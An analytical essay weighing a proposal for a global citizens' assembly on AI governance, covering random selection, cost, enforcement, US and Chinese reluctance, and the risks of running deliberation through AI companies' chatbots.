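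The Global Assembly on climate change tried a global lottery in 2021. It picked 100 places at random, weighted by population, and local organisations recruited people there. This method doesn't need a list of everyone on Earth, but it gives the recruiters a lot of influence over who hears about the assembly. In China and other authoritarian countries, the organiser would also need the government's permission or at least its tolerance. Members there might be afraid to criticise the government, so they may not be independent even if the assembly's funding and staff are.

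France's climate convention cost more than €5 million for 150 members. At that rate, 500 members would cost about €17 million, before the extra travel and interpretation. That is roughly what Anthropic gave to Public First Action. The AI industry or a large government could afford it, but the assembly is supposed to be independent of both. Many foundations with an interest in AI also get their money from technology fortunes. Raising the money from several kinds of donors, and collecting all of it before the lottery, would reasonably protect the assembly's independence.

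**Authority.** Landemore's August essay describes a global AI "constitution" with the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments cite. Landemore adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint research or AI chips. Somebody would have to impose those penalties. The threat might work on a small country, but it is hard to take seriously against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

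An assembly may do better with a narrower role. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately. Members would not have to respond to events in real time or enforce anything, and their review can still embarrass an official who broke a published limit.

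There is little sign that Washington or Beijing would listen. On 29 September, six days after the proposal appeared, the heads of leading AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The US government declined to create an American regulator, so it is unlikely to defer to 500 people from around the world.

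The two governments also have their own channel. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) is a panel discussion held two weeks before Trump and President Xi Jinping planned to meet. If the two governments ever agree to slow down, they will probably want inspectors both approve. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to show that shared rules succeed where voluntary promises fail. But governments negotiated that treaty, so the example also shows how much shared rules depend on them.

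Earlier plans have run into this problem. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023). In 2024 Landemore hoped a UN summit in New York would launch a permanent global assembly, but the agreement governments adopted there didn't create one.

Time is another difficulty. In August Landemore had written that an in-person global process would be the right choice if people had a few years, but that they might not. Landemore proposed starting with an online consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, followed by live online deliberation and then national and global assemblies. This would be much faster, but it would hand selection, moderation and much of the analysis to the companies. Landemore acknowledges that their models aren't neutral, citing an *Economist* investigation that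 found some were more secular or individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries.

A quick global assembly could also do harm if people treated its conclusions as final. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another forum post, imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that judged air pollution urgent and climate change a distant concern. Politicians could have quoted that judgment for decades. Its author also expected few assemblies to raise AI safety on their own. A fixed expiry date for the recommendations and a new lottery every two years would limit the damage, though both would add to the cost.

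The proposal is therefore unlikely to determine how fast AI develops any time soon. But it could give governments other than those of the United States and China a common set of demands, and show negotiators which limits people in very different countries would accept. To do this, the organisers would need a sponsor that promised to respond publicly. A group of middle-sized countries could make that promise without waiting for the United States and China.
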